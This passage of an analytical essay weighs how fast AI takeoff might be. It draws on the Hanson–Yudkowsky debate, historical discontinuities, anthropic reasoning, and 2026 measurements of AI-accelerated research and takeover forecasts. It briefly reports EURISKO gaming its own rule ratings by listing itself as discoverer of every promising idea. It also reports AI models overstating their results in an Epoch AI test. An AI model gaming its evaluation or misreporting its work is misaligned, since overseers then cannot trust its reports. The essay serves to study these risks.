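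Hanson's series includes one change in minds, the arrival of humans, and the speedup that came with it was about as large as the others. This would be good evidence against Yudkowsky, except that Hanson's measure changed from brain size to output at the same point, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

### The hammer and the hemlock

Hanson objected to the choice between superficial analogies and deep causes. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", he argued that all reasoning ignores some details to concentrate on others, and that which details matter depends on the question. To work out how hard a hammer hits, one needs to know its length, head weight and recoil, but to decide whether it would look good on a wall, one needs to know its texture and color. Comparing a hammer to a mask because they have similar colors is therefore sensible when choosing a wall decoration, but silly when estimating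 the effort of carrying the hammer around.

A new kind of mind can differ from a farm in almost every way and still resemble it in the ways that matter for growth. Hanson described Yudkowsky's scenario as a sudden speedup caused by a stronger feedback loop, in a system whose capacity depends mainly on what it knows. Economists have studied such systems for decades, and thousands of researchers have tested economic concepts on real cases. Yudkowsky developed his concept of optimization largely on his own. Hanson thought it was far too easy to invent new concepts for distant events, and wanted people to show first that their concepts were useful for understanding familiar ones.

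Yudkowsky replied the next day in "Whence Your Abstractions?" that the hammer examples assume someone already knows which features matter. Hanson had written that how hard a hammer is to carry depends on its volume and mass. A thin pin ten feet long has little of either, but would be awkward to fit in a toolbox. People realize that shape matters too by imagining how to pack the pin, which is causal reasoning.

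He illustrated the difference with Socrates's death from drinking hemlock. One could predict the death because other people who drank hemlock died, or because one knows what the poison does to nerves and muscles. Only the second method would work for the first person ever to drink it. Yudkowsky thought AI was in that position. He wrote that to use one word for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI "is very nearly to finish your thesis right ...", because anyone who groups them this way has already assumed that AI will behave like the rest. He would compare the arrival of AI only to the dawn of life, and only in size.

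Hanson answered that everything is new to us at some point, and that we can only understand it with concepts learned from older things. This is true, but it doesn't show that growth rates are the right concept for AI. Yudkowsky's complaint has a similar weakness. Setting AI apart from farming and industry because it changes the optimizer is also a choice of category, and it also settles much of the argument.

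Hanson's method has the advantage of giving numbers, which events can prove wrong. It can't show that AI belongs in the series, and Hanson put the chance that the past pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half. The weak inside view can handle something new, but by Yudkowsky's own account it supports claims such as "things should speed up here", not claims about how much they should speed up. He needed further assumptions to get from there to a takeoff within "weeks or hours".

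Someone who accepts neither method entirely can still track the new sector while it is small. In his comments on Garfinkel's review, Christiano imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. When it makes up a tenth of all output, it adds about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds about ten. He thought this growth would probably still be slow by his own test, and people could measure it as it happened.

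## Which crude systems are remembered and which are forgotten

Hanson's growth modes, like the single examples people cite, were all successes. Writers choose the first cell, the human brain and the Internet because they know what these became. Hardly anyone cites a molecule that copied itself for a while and then fell apart, or a computer network that shut down. This makes the sample biased even if every account in it is accurate.

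Suppose there have been 1,000 crude systems in history, that 300 of them could improve themselves, and that ten of the 1,000 later transformed the world.

| | Took off | Stalled | Chance of taking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could improve itself | 9 | 291 | 3% |
| Could not | 1 | 699 | 0.1% |

In this example, 97% of the systems that can improve themselves stall. Someone who studies only the successes sees only the "took off" column, where nine out of ten systems have this ability, and may conclude that a system with it will probably take off. The column would look the same if only one self-improving system had ever stalled, and the chance of takeoff would then be 90%. We can't tell these two cases apart without counting the failures. The ability is rarely enough for a takeoff, though it makes one about 20 times as likely.

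### Large brains and clever programs that stalled

Toothed whales had large brains long before humans did. In 2004 Lori Marino and colleagues reported from fossil skulls that these animals' brains grew relative to their bodies about 35 million years ago, and that the brains of dolphins and their close relatives grew again about 15 million years ago. An observer ten million years ago might well have expected dolphins to become the dominant species on Earth. But dolphins lack hands and fire, and they still have no technology beyond a few simple tools.

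Octopuses have eight capable arms, but most live for only a year or two, and the mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out that a short life leaves less time to benefit from learning, so natural selection may not favor a greater ability to learn.

The French network Minitel was ahead of the Internet for years. France's telephone company launched it nationwide in 1982 and gave households free terminals, which they used to look up phone numbers, book train tickets and chat. About 25 million people used it in the late 1990s, but it closed in 2012. The terminals could display text and simple graphics but couldn't run new programs. Internet users could install a browser on computers they already owned, while upgrading Minitel would have meant replacing millions of terminals.

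Lenat's programs are closer to what proponents of fast takeoff have in mind. His first, AM (1976), started with basic ideas about sets and arrived at numbers, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) recalls that AM seemed to bring superintelligent machines within reach, but no automated mathematicians followed.

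Haase's explanation is that AM could not always build on its own discoveries. It arrived at the concept of numbers by finding lists of the same length and replacing every item in them with the same symbol, so that a list of four symbols could stand for four. AM used the rule behind this step once. The rule worked on only a few kinds of pattern, all fixed in advance, and couldn't be applied to its own results.

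This limits a program severely. A program that starts with 100 concepts and can combine them two at a time has at most 10,000 combinations to try. If it can also combine the results, it has about 100 million to try in the next round.

Lenat gave a different reason in *EURISKO* (1983). AM invented concepts by making small changes to short pieces of code, and in the programming language he used, short pieces of code often happened to describe useful mathematics. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the changes stopped producing much of value. AM also needed new rules of thumb for each new field it opened up but couldn't find them, which Lenat and Brown saw as its ultimate limit in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*.

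Lenat conceived EURISKO in 1976 to find rules of thumb by itself. In the 1981 *Traveller* tournament, most of its opponents entered about 20 huge ships. EURISKO's winning fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armored and carrying many small weapons. But Lenat had added 146 concepts about the game by hand. He also checked the program about every 12 hours during its 1,300 hours of computing and deleted rules he thought were bad. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win.

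EURISKO was much less successful at improving itself, and its changes to the code that controlled it always led to bugs. One of its new rules earned almost the highest possible rating by listing itself as a discoverer of every promising idea. Lenat had to put some of the code where the program couldn't change it.

Even these failures are a biased selection. People remember EURISKO, for example, because it won a tournament. A list of failures can also mislead. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said that impressive demonstrations had been the main evidence in every earlier AI boom, and that the current boom looked no different. That boom has since gone much further than the earlier ones. Estimating how often a promising start leads to something big requires a sample of both successes and failures.

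### A survey of sudden progress

AI Impacts (2019) tried to build such a sample for technology. Its researchers collected about 90 suggestions of sudden progress by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt-looking graphs. For each case they studied, they chose something measurable, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day, and gathered historical records.

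They measured a jump by how many years early the progress came, so a century's worth of progress right after a century of none did not count. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly departed from it.

The researchers examined 38 trends. According to AI Impacts, they found 88 jumps of at least ten years, of which 39 were worth at least a century. Only 14 of these large jumps were robust, and they came from ten events:

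| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a human-made object | 227 |
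| First nonstop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

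Many of these jumps were in narrow measures. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) notes that the first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times as powerful as earlier explosives of the same weight, but not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power.

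A jump doesn't always lead to further progress. After the great pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss, and apparently nobody built a larger ship for about 40 years. But Grace found that 15 of the trends had sharp changes in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of them at least one such change came with a jump. She considers this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

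The speed record for crossing the Atlantic shows how steady progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' first plane flew at about 30 miles per hour in 1903, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners a few years later. Planes kept getting faster but couldn't set the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first nonstop flight across, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Anyone who had followed the speed and range of planes could have predicted this jump.

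### The base rate and its problems

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. The average rate of these jumps was about 0.1% per trend per year, which implies about a 2% chance of one in a given trend over 20 years. Large, robust jumps made up about 14% of all progress in the average trend.

AI Impacts treats these figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar technologies jump, because its researchers were looking for jumps. They also needed good records, so they may have missed some jumps, especially before 1800. They used their own judgment to decide what the earlier trend was.

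The survey also can't show how often technologies transform the world, because a technology can do so without causing a jump in any quantity someone has chosen to measure. The survey found no robust jump from the printing press in book production or prices, and none from penicillin in deaths from syphilis. Large jumps can also come from technologies that change little, such as a gun that shoots 25 miles into the air.

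The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the first of these problems in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were presumably not thinking about discontinuities. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. He assumed that a closer look would confirm a third of those 12 as large and robust, which gives four out of 50, or roughly 10%. A commenter from AI Impacts replied that its researchers had studied eight of the same technologies and found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. The commenter still suspected the true rate was lower, because a broad category such as robotics contains many technologies, and a discontinuity in any one of them is enough for the category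 to count.

### Is AI part of the sample?

If AI is an ordinary technology, any particular measure of it has about a 1% chance of a large jump per decade, going by the survey's rate. With 100 independent measures, the chance of a large jump in at least one would be nearly 10% a year. Many of these jumps would be as unimportant as the altitude of the Paris Gun. Real measures of AI also tend to move together, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

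Sempere raised his estimate of the chance of a jump in AI to about 30%, with a 2% chance per year if AI does jump. He based this on his forecasting experience and on the possibility that GPT-3 had been a jump, and admitted that he had no principled method. He added that the historical rates might apply only while humans do the research.

Earlier sections covered two reasons proponents of fast takeoff give for treating AI as an exception, a strong feedback loop and a simple undiscovered algorithm. A third is that developers who have built one powerful AI can quickly run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts answers that this is true of all software, and that copying can make an existing jump larger but doesn't create one. For example, a new audio player can spread to millions of computers within days, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse.

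A fourth reason is that a new kind of technology may start at a high level. The first airplane was already about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build a tiny one first. AI Impacts replies that width didn't matter much, and that when something does matter, people have usually been pursuing it by other means, so there is a record to compare with. For instance, an AI that could suddenly earn enormous profits would show up as a jump in the long record of how well people turn resources into profit.

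Whether a simple, powerful algorithm for intelligence exists is a fact about computation, so a proponent can rightly object that bridge spans and ship sizes are no evidence about it. But the survey is evidence of how often people find valuable ideas that make a large difference all at once, and anyone who expects such an idea in AI has to explain why it is easier to miss there than elsewhere.

A commenter on Sempere's essay objected, more basically, that nearly everything looks continuous to someone with enough hindsight and records. The important question is whether other groups have time to respond. European ships improved gradually, but this did not help the Aztecs. Alexander makes a similar point in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, where he imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal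 reports some progress on a benchmark, but when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Neither year would look unusual in a survey of jumps.

### Why we were bound to find intelligence on Earth

More research could correct the bias in which technologies people cite, but the biological cases have a further bias that is harder to remove. Observers can only find themselves in worlds that produced observers. This observer selection effect, which is also behind Carter's hard steps, applies to everything intelligence requires, perhaps including the first replicator and complex cells. It does not apply to the Internet, since people would be here to study history without it.

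Shulman and Bostrom compare a case where intelligence evolves on most planets that have life with one where it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. In both cases, people on Earth would find that they had evolved. It is therefore unclear whether human evolution is evidence that intelligence is easy to produce, as some have claimed when arguing that engineers will soon produce it too.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all actual observers of some relevant kind. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for theories in which more observers like you exist.

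Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates 1,000 people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You are in one of the rooms but don't know its number.

Under the self-sampling assumption alone, heads and tails start out equally likely. If you then learn that your room is one of the first ten, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone is in those rooms if the coin lands heads, but only 1% of people are if it lands tails. If you add the self-indication assumption, tails starts out 100 times as likely, since it creates 100 times as many people. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms then brings the odds back to even.

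Suppose intelligence arises on 1,000 planets if it is easy to evolve and on only one if it is hard, and you initially think the two cases are equally likely. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, you learn nothing from your own existence, because in both cases all observers live on planets where intelligence evolved. Under the self-indication assumption, the easy case becomes 1,000 times as likely as the hard one.

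The second answer supports the view that intelligence is easy to produce, but it draws very strong conclusions from very little. In the case of one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, it would outweigh even scientific evidence that favored hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one. It would also make you certain that there are infinitely many observers like you, if you initially gave this any chance at all. Shulman and Bostrom don't choose between the two approaches, and look for evidence that someone who rejects the self-indication assumption could also accept.

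### Intelligence outside the human line

Some evidence about how easily intelligence evolves comes from convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar abilities. Our existence guarantees that our own ancestors became intelligent, but it doesn't require octopuses to be clever.

For example, suppose you think echolocation is equally likely to exist on every planet with observers or on only 1% of them. Humans didn't need bats to evolve, so we could easily have found ourselves on a planet without echolocation. Finding it on Earth makes the first possibility 100 times as likely as the second.

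The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and some tool use. Our line separated from that of crows about 300 million years ago and from that of elephants about 100 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube, without training. Several lines therefore became fairly intelligent separately, which is good evidence that animals with nervous systems don't need extraordinary luck to evolve this much intelligence.

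The evidence has limits, because these animals also inherited things from the ancestors they share with us. Eyes evolved in many forms, for example, but all use the same family of light-sensitive proteins, which the common ancestor already had. That ancestor's nerve cells might likewise have had some rare property that made intelligence possible later. It might also be impossible to extend an octopus's way of thinking to human level, just as a chess program can't easily learn to do other things.

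Shulman's slides list three explanations that remain open under the self-sampling assumption. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the step to it from the level of a chimpanzee or crow may be very hard, or the common ancestor's brain may have been unusually easy to build on. The hard-steps model suggests at most one very hard step after our line split from that of chimpanzees, but it can't rule that one out.

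Octopuses, crows, elephants and dolphins show that intelligence is easy to reach, but they are also examples of systems that stalled, since none went on to develop farming or science. If we count five clever lineages including our own, one in five took off. As an estimate of the odds of takeoff, that could be too high, because on planets where no lineage took off, nobody is there to count. It could also be too low, because humans now dominate the planet and have driven many species extinct, so the other lineages may have lost their chance.

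## How AI development differs from the historical cases, and what its progress shows

Octopuses, crows and elephants are evidence of how easily natural selection finds intelligence, but AI companies search for it differently. One can compare the two searches at three levels: the search process, what it finds, and how that affects the world. For humans, these are natural selection, the human brain and our species' dominance of the planet. For AI, they are research and training, the trained model, and the model's effects on the economy and on further research.

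Arguments about takeoff often use evidence from one level to support a conclusion about another. In the hominid variation argument, the evidence is an effect, the power of humans, and the conclusion is that a search can suddenly find much better minds. Christiano replies that evolution's search had only recently begun to favor what makes humans powerful. If culture explains the leap in human power, the effects changed enormously while brains stayed much the same.

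### Breeding a mind or designing one

Programmers use two algorithms to train an AI to play Pac-Man. One chooses moves based on what is on the screen, and the other, a learning algorithm, repeatedly adjusts the first so that it plays better. Natural selection adjusted brains in a roughly similar way, so many people expect an automated search to find general intelligence in computers, as selection did in apes.

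Steven Byrnes, who thinks the brain runs a simple algorithm that nobody has discovered, rejected this analogy in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). The analogy requires three conditions to hold at once: an automated search finds the intelligent program, the search does most of the design work while engineers struggle to understand the result, and the finished program is intelligent without the search still running. Byrnes thought AI might well meet two of these conditions, but not all three.

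He argued that automated search suits programs that run quickly but are too complicated for anyone to write by hand. A program that recognizes trucks, for example, can run thousands of times a second but has to handle trucks of every shape and color. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, so nobody can try millions of them, but they rest on fairly simple principles that people can work out, and people wrote all the well-known ones. The Wright brothers likewise took ideas from soaring birds without using an evolutionary process to design their aircraft.

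Byrnes preferred to compare the genome to the code that engineers write, a lifetime of learning to training, and an adult's mind to the trained model. In this analogy, engineers take the place of evolution. If he is right, the millions of years between apes and humans correspond to years of research, and we can judge its speed by watching researchers.

Large language models fit each picture only in part. Engineers wrote the code that trains them, as Byrnes expected. But most of the models' abilities came from training, engineers understand little of how these abilities work, and a finished model can answer questions without further training. Byrnes acknowledged in 2021 that GPT-3 learned something from the text in its prompt, but he didn't think this would be enough for general intelligence. Models of the same broad type have since learned to do far more than GPT-3 could. The closer these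 models get to powerful AI, the better the comparison with evolution fits.

An AI that does AI research also has no close counterpart in human evolution, because it takes part in the same search that produced it. The nearest biological case is the feedback loop between accurate copying and longer genomes, in which evolved molecules improved the process that had produced them.

### Where machines have the advantage

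A person's skills die with them, and a child has to learn almost everything again. A company can copy a trained model, with all its skills, in minutes. This favors much faster change than in biology, where even a useful mutation takes many generations to spread. But every copy needs chips to run on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of coding agents (AIs that write and run code by themselves) a day, at list prices. The heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth a day.

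Machines are also faster than brains. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip can take billions of steps. New generations of models also arrive faster than human generations, which take about 25 years. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Faster thinking doesn't shorten an experiment, though. Even a researcher who thinks a thousand times as fast has to wait three weeks for the result of a three-week training run.

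Human brains have to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, while an AI model can use an entire data center. Models can therefore grow faster than brains did until they fill the existing data centers. Further growth then requires building more data centers, along with the chips and power stations they need.

AI development also has the advantage of deliberate design, because engineers can plan a machine whose parts are useless until they all fit together. Planning of this kind tends to make change faster. It also favors smoother change if Christiano is right that developers aim for usefulness throughout, although training can still produce results they don't expect.

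Yudkowsky thinks the most important difference is that an AI has access to its own code. An AI can write the code that trains its successor, while no animal can rewrite its genome. This favors faster change, though the access is less direct than in his example of an AI that installs a better memory algorithm in itself. A model's abilities depend on billions of numbers that nobody knows how to rewrite by hand, so an AI with an idea for a better mind mostly has to change the training code, run experiments and train a new model, as a human researcher would. Each round can take weeks or months.

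Machines are at a disadvantage in training because natural selection acts on everything that affects an animal's survival, while AI developers have to supply the training signal themselves. They have made large gains in programming and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, because a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that the method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction.

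Most of these differences favor faster change in AI, and hardly anyone doubts that AI will change faster than brains did. But evolution was so slow that this tells us little about the speed of takeoff. Human brains took about three million years to triple in size. A process a million times as fast would take three years, and one ten thousand times as fast would take three centuries.

### Three patterns to look for

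Each kind of historical case suggests something we could observe in AI.

| Pattern | Historical case | What it would look like in AI |
|---|---|---|
| A long quiet period, then a break | The first replicator, early humans | A new kind of system overtakes everything else, and the record of earlier systems gives little warning |
| Steady growth with a burst | The Internet in 1995 and 1996 | Progress speeds up for reasons that can apply only once, then returns to its earlier rate |
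| A feedback loop that strengthens | Copying accuracy and genome length, human culture | Progress speeds up because of AI's own work, and continues to speed up as AI does more of it |

The patterns are hard to tell apart at first, because a burst and a strengthening loop both begin with a steeper line. A break would come from something other than the older systems, so it could happen at any time, even while they are improving steadily. Measurements of current models therefore can't rule out the kind of takeoff Byrnes expects.

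### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI completes 50% of the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It gives models tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

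Several people have estimated how fast the horizon grows. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) compared growth in the early years with growth in 2024 and 2025. METR (2026) recalculated the trend in January using a revised set of tasks. Most recently, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

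| Period | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average up to 2025 | about 210 days | Greenblatt |
| 2024 | about 185 days | Greenblatt |
| January to August 2025 | about 135 days | Greenblatt |
| Since 2024, as estimated in January 2026 | 89 days (109 with the older tasks) | METR |
| Estimate of November 2026 | about 110 days | Kinniment and colleagues |

The periods overlap and the tasks changed, so small differences in the table mean little. But the horizon is now growing roughly twice as fast as it used to. It was about an hour in March 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

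So far, progress looks more like a burst than a loop that keeps strengthening, because the doubling time fell and then stayed roughly the same. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, explained the faster growth in a similar way. It put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable part of spending on computing power. Companies can make that shift only once, just as Internet users could switch from plain text to pictures only once. A doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not come by November.

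Forecasters have found it hard to keep up with AI progress. On January 14, Ajeya Cotra of METR made predictions for 2026. Within weeks, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in Planned Obsolescence, that her software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

The horizon is less certain than its growth rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for a single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But METR may have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could distort the growth rate too.

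AI's success at tidy tasks may also be a poor guide to its performance on ordinary work. OpenAI estimated that between March and October 2026, the share of real research tasks its agents finished on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to these four figures gives a horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months. With only four figures the estimate is rough, but AI's horizon on real research seems to be about a twelfth of the longest horizon on METR's tasks, and to be growing somewhat more slowly.

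*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further, arguing from similar data that the gap between forecasts and real work inside OpenAI and Google is widening every month. Measured at an 80% success rate instead of 50%, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The success rate matters for takeoff because an agent that fails half the time still needs people to check its work.

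AI is weakest at work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI that runs experiments well but can't identify which are worth running would speed up research without taking it over.

### Measuring the feedback loop

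Time horizons measure what AI can do, while a takeoff through self-improvement depends on how much AI speeds up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt by outsiders to measure this speedup. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff.

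They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement). Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests into one scale, its own version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. Scores on this scale have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

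*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one treats the tests, and fall to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. The estimates also depend on non-public models. With public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speedup. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Readers can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. One skeptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) said the report "is missing too much".

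Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. This can be consistent with progress only doubling, because AI may not speed up all of the work. If it makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the whole takes half as long. To make the whole four times as fast, AI would have to speed up 82% of the work by the same factor. The work that AI doesn't speed up soon takes most of the time. That work might include launching training runs, since OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 35% of tasks that involved launching one, compared with 79% of tasks that involved monitoring one.

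Whether the loop is strengthening also depends on how the pace responds to further progress, so a doubled pace alone doesn't show that it is. Suppose AI research now moves at twice its old speed, and each further "year" of progress (the amount that used to take a year) multiplies the speed by r. The next such year then takes 1/2 of a calendar year, the one after it 1/(2r), and the one after that 1/(2r²).

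| r | Calendar time for five "years" of progress | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.5 years | The pace stays at double |
| 1.2 | 1.8 years | The formula reaches infinity after 3 years |
| 1.5 | 1.3 years | The formula reaches infinity after 1.5 years |

Real progress would hit some limit before infinity, but the table shows how much depends on r. All three cases look identical for the first six months. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes Anthropic's scores as a line that suddenly became about twice as steep around October 2025. That fits r = 1 as well as it fits the beginning of a curve. METR's best argument for a higher r is that AI's share of the credit has grown, and that METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next 12 months. But METR isn't confident in that finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several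 times during the investigation.

Other evidence from late 2026 is mixed. In November, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of its models' pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. METR calculated from this record that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown instead. However, the record covers only how well the models predict OpenAI's own code.

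Epoch AI tested invention more directly in October. It asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, one achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method. The test suggests that AI still contributes more by carrying out research than by coming up with ideas, which fits the weakness in judgment that METR found.

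Forecasts have nevertheless changed a lot. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance somewhat below one half, and notes that small differences in acceleration can shift such dates greatly. Mother Jones reports that even most people who fear AI takeover think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

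Christiano, long the leading defender of a slow takeoff, now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time*. A takeover that soon would come before world output had doubled in four years, contrary to his 2018 prediction. Yudkowsky would also have been right to warn that a takeoff would show up in economic growth too late.

### Why doubling times don't compare

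A doubling time depends as much on the quantity chosen as on how fast anything is changing. If the side of a square doubles every ten months, the area of the same square doubles every five. AI's doubling time of 3.6 months therefore can't be meaningfully compared with the 7 to 11 months in which the number of computers on the Internet doubled in the late 1980s, and the two figures don't show that AI is growing two or three times as fast.

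Some measures of AI progress can't usefully be said to double. Epoch AI's index merges many tests into one scale with an arbitrary zero point, so a score of 160 isn't twice as good as 80, and progress can only be measured in points gained. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record, or about four months of progress at that rate. Loss, a model's error in predicting text, falls toward a floor because no model can predict text perfectly. A small drop near that floor may bring a large gain in ability or hardly any.

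A fairer method is to compare each quantity with its own past, as AI Impacts does when it counts years of progress.

| Measure | Pace compared with its own earlier trend |
|---|---|
| US Internet traffic, 1995 and 1996 | 3.3 times |
| Time horizons, November 2026 | about 2 times |
| Anthropic's test scores, October 2025 to October 2026 | 1.9 times |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss, since early 2026 | about 7 times |

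By this standard, the speedup at Anthropic has been smaller than the Internet's in the 1990s. It put the company about 0.9 years ahead of its old trend, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. The exception is pretraining loss, where nine months at seven times the old pace equal more than five years of earlier progress. If that pace held for 20 months in total, the lead would reach ten years. If the fall in loss continues and brings a matching gain in ability, it would be the first measure of AI here to show a discontinuity rather than a burst of faster progress.

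Even these ratios depend on the starting point chosen for the earlier trend, and they don't measure how close AI is to any threshold. Internet traffic, for example, grew faster than AI's test scores have, but more traffic would never have enabled the network to design its successor.

### Whether advances spread

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project could keep its gains to itself. If advances stayed with the companies that made them, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would keep falling further behind. In late 2026 they trail the leading public models by some months. Chimpanzees, in contrast, acquired none of our ancestors' advances in more than six million years. The leading companies are even closer to each other. About a week after Claude Fable 5.2 set its record, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

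A follower that stays six months behind the leader can still fall further behind in ability if progress speeds up. When time horizons double every seven months, the leader's horizon is 1.8 times as long as the follower's. With a doubling every 3.6 months it is 3.2 times as long, and with one every 1.8 months it would be ten times as long. In a fast enough takeoff, even a rival that copies everything within six months might be unable to compete.

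Comparing public models also understates the leaders' advantage. Anthropic's three internal models were better than anything it had released, and its researchers were already using such models to build the next ones. Rivals can train on a public model's answers, but they don't have access to internal models.

Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently believes that its methods would work for its competitors, as Hanson would expect, and that it can keep some of those methods secret for a while. Months of secrecy made little difference when industrial growth took decades to spread, but they would matter much more if AI research sped up several times over.

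### The predictions of 2008

In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky was right about what kind of AI would come first. Hanson thought that computer emulations of human brains would probably arrive before hand-coded AI, but these are still far from ready. Hanson also saw promise in Cyc, the database of everyday knowledge that Lenat's staff entered by hand. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc understood almost nothing about the real world. Today's leading models learned from text and don't rely on Cyc.

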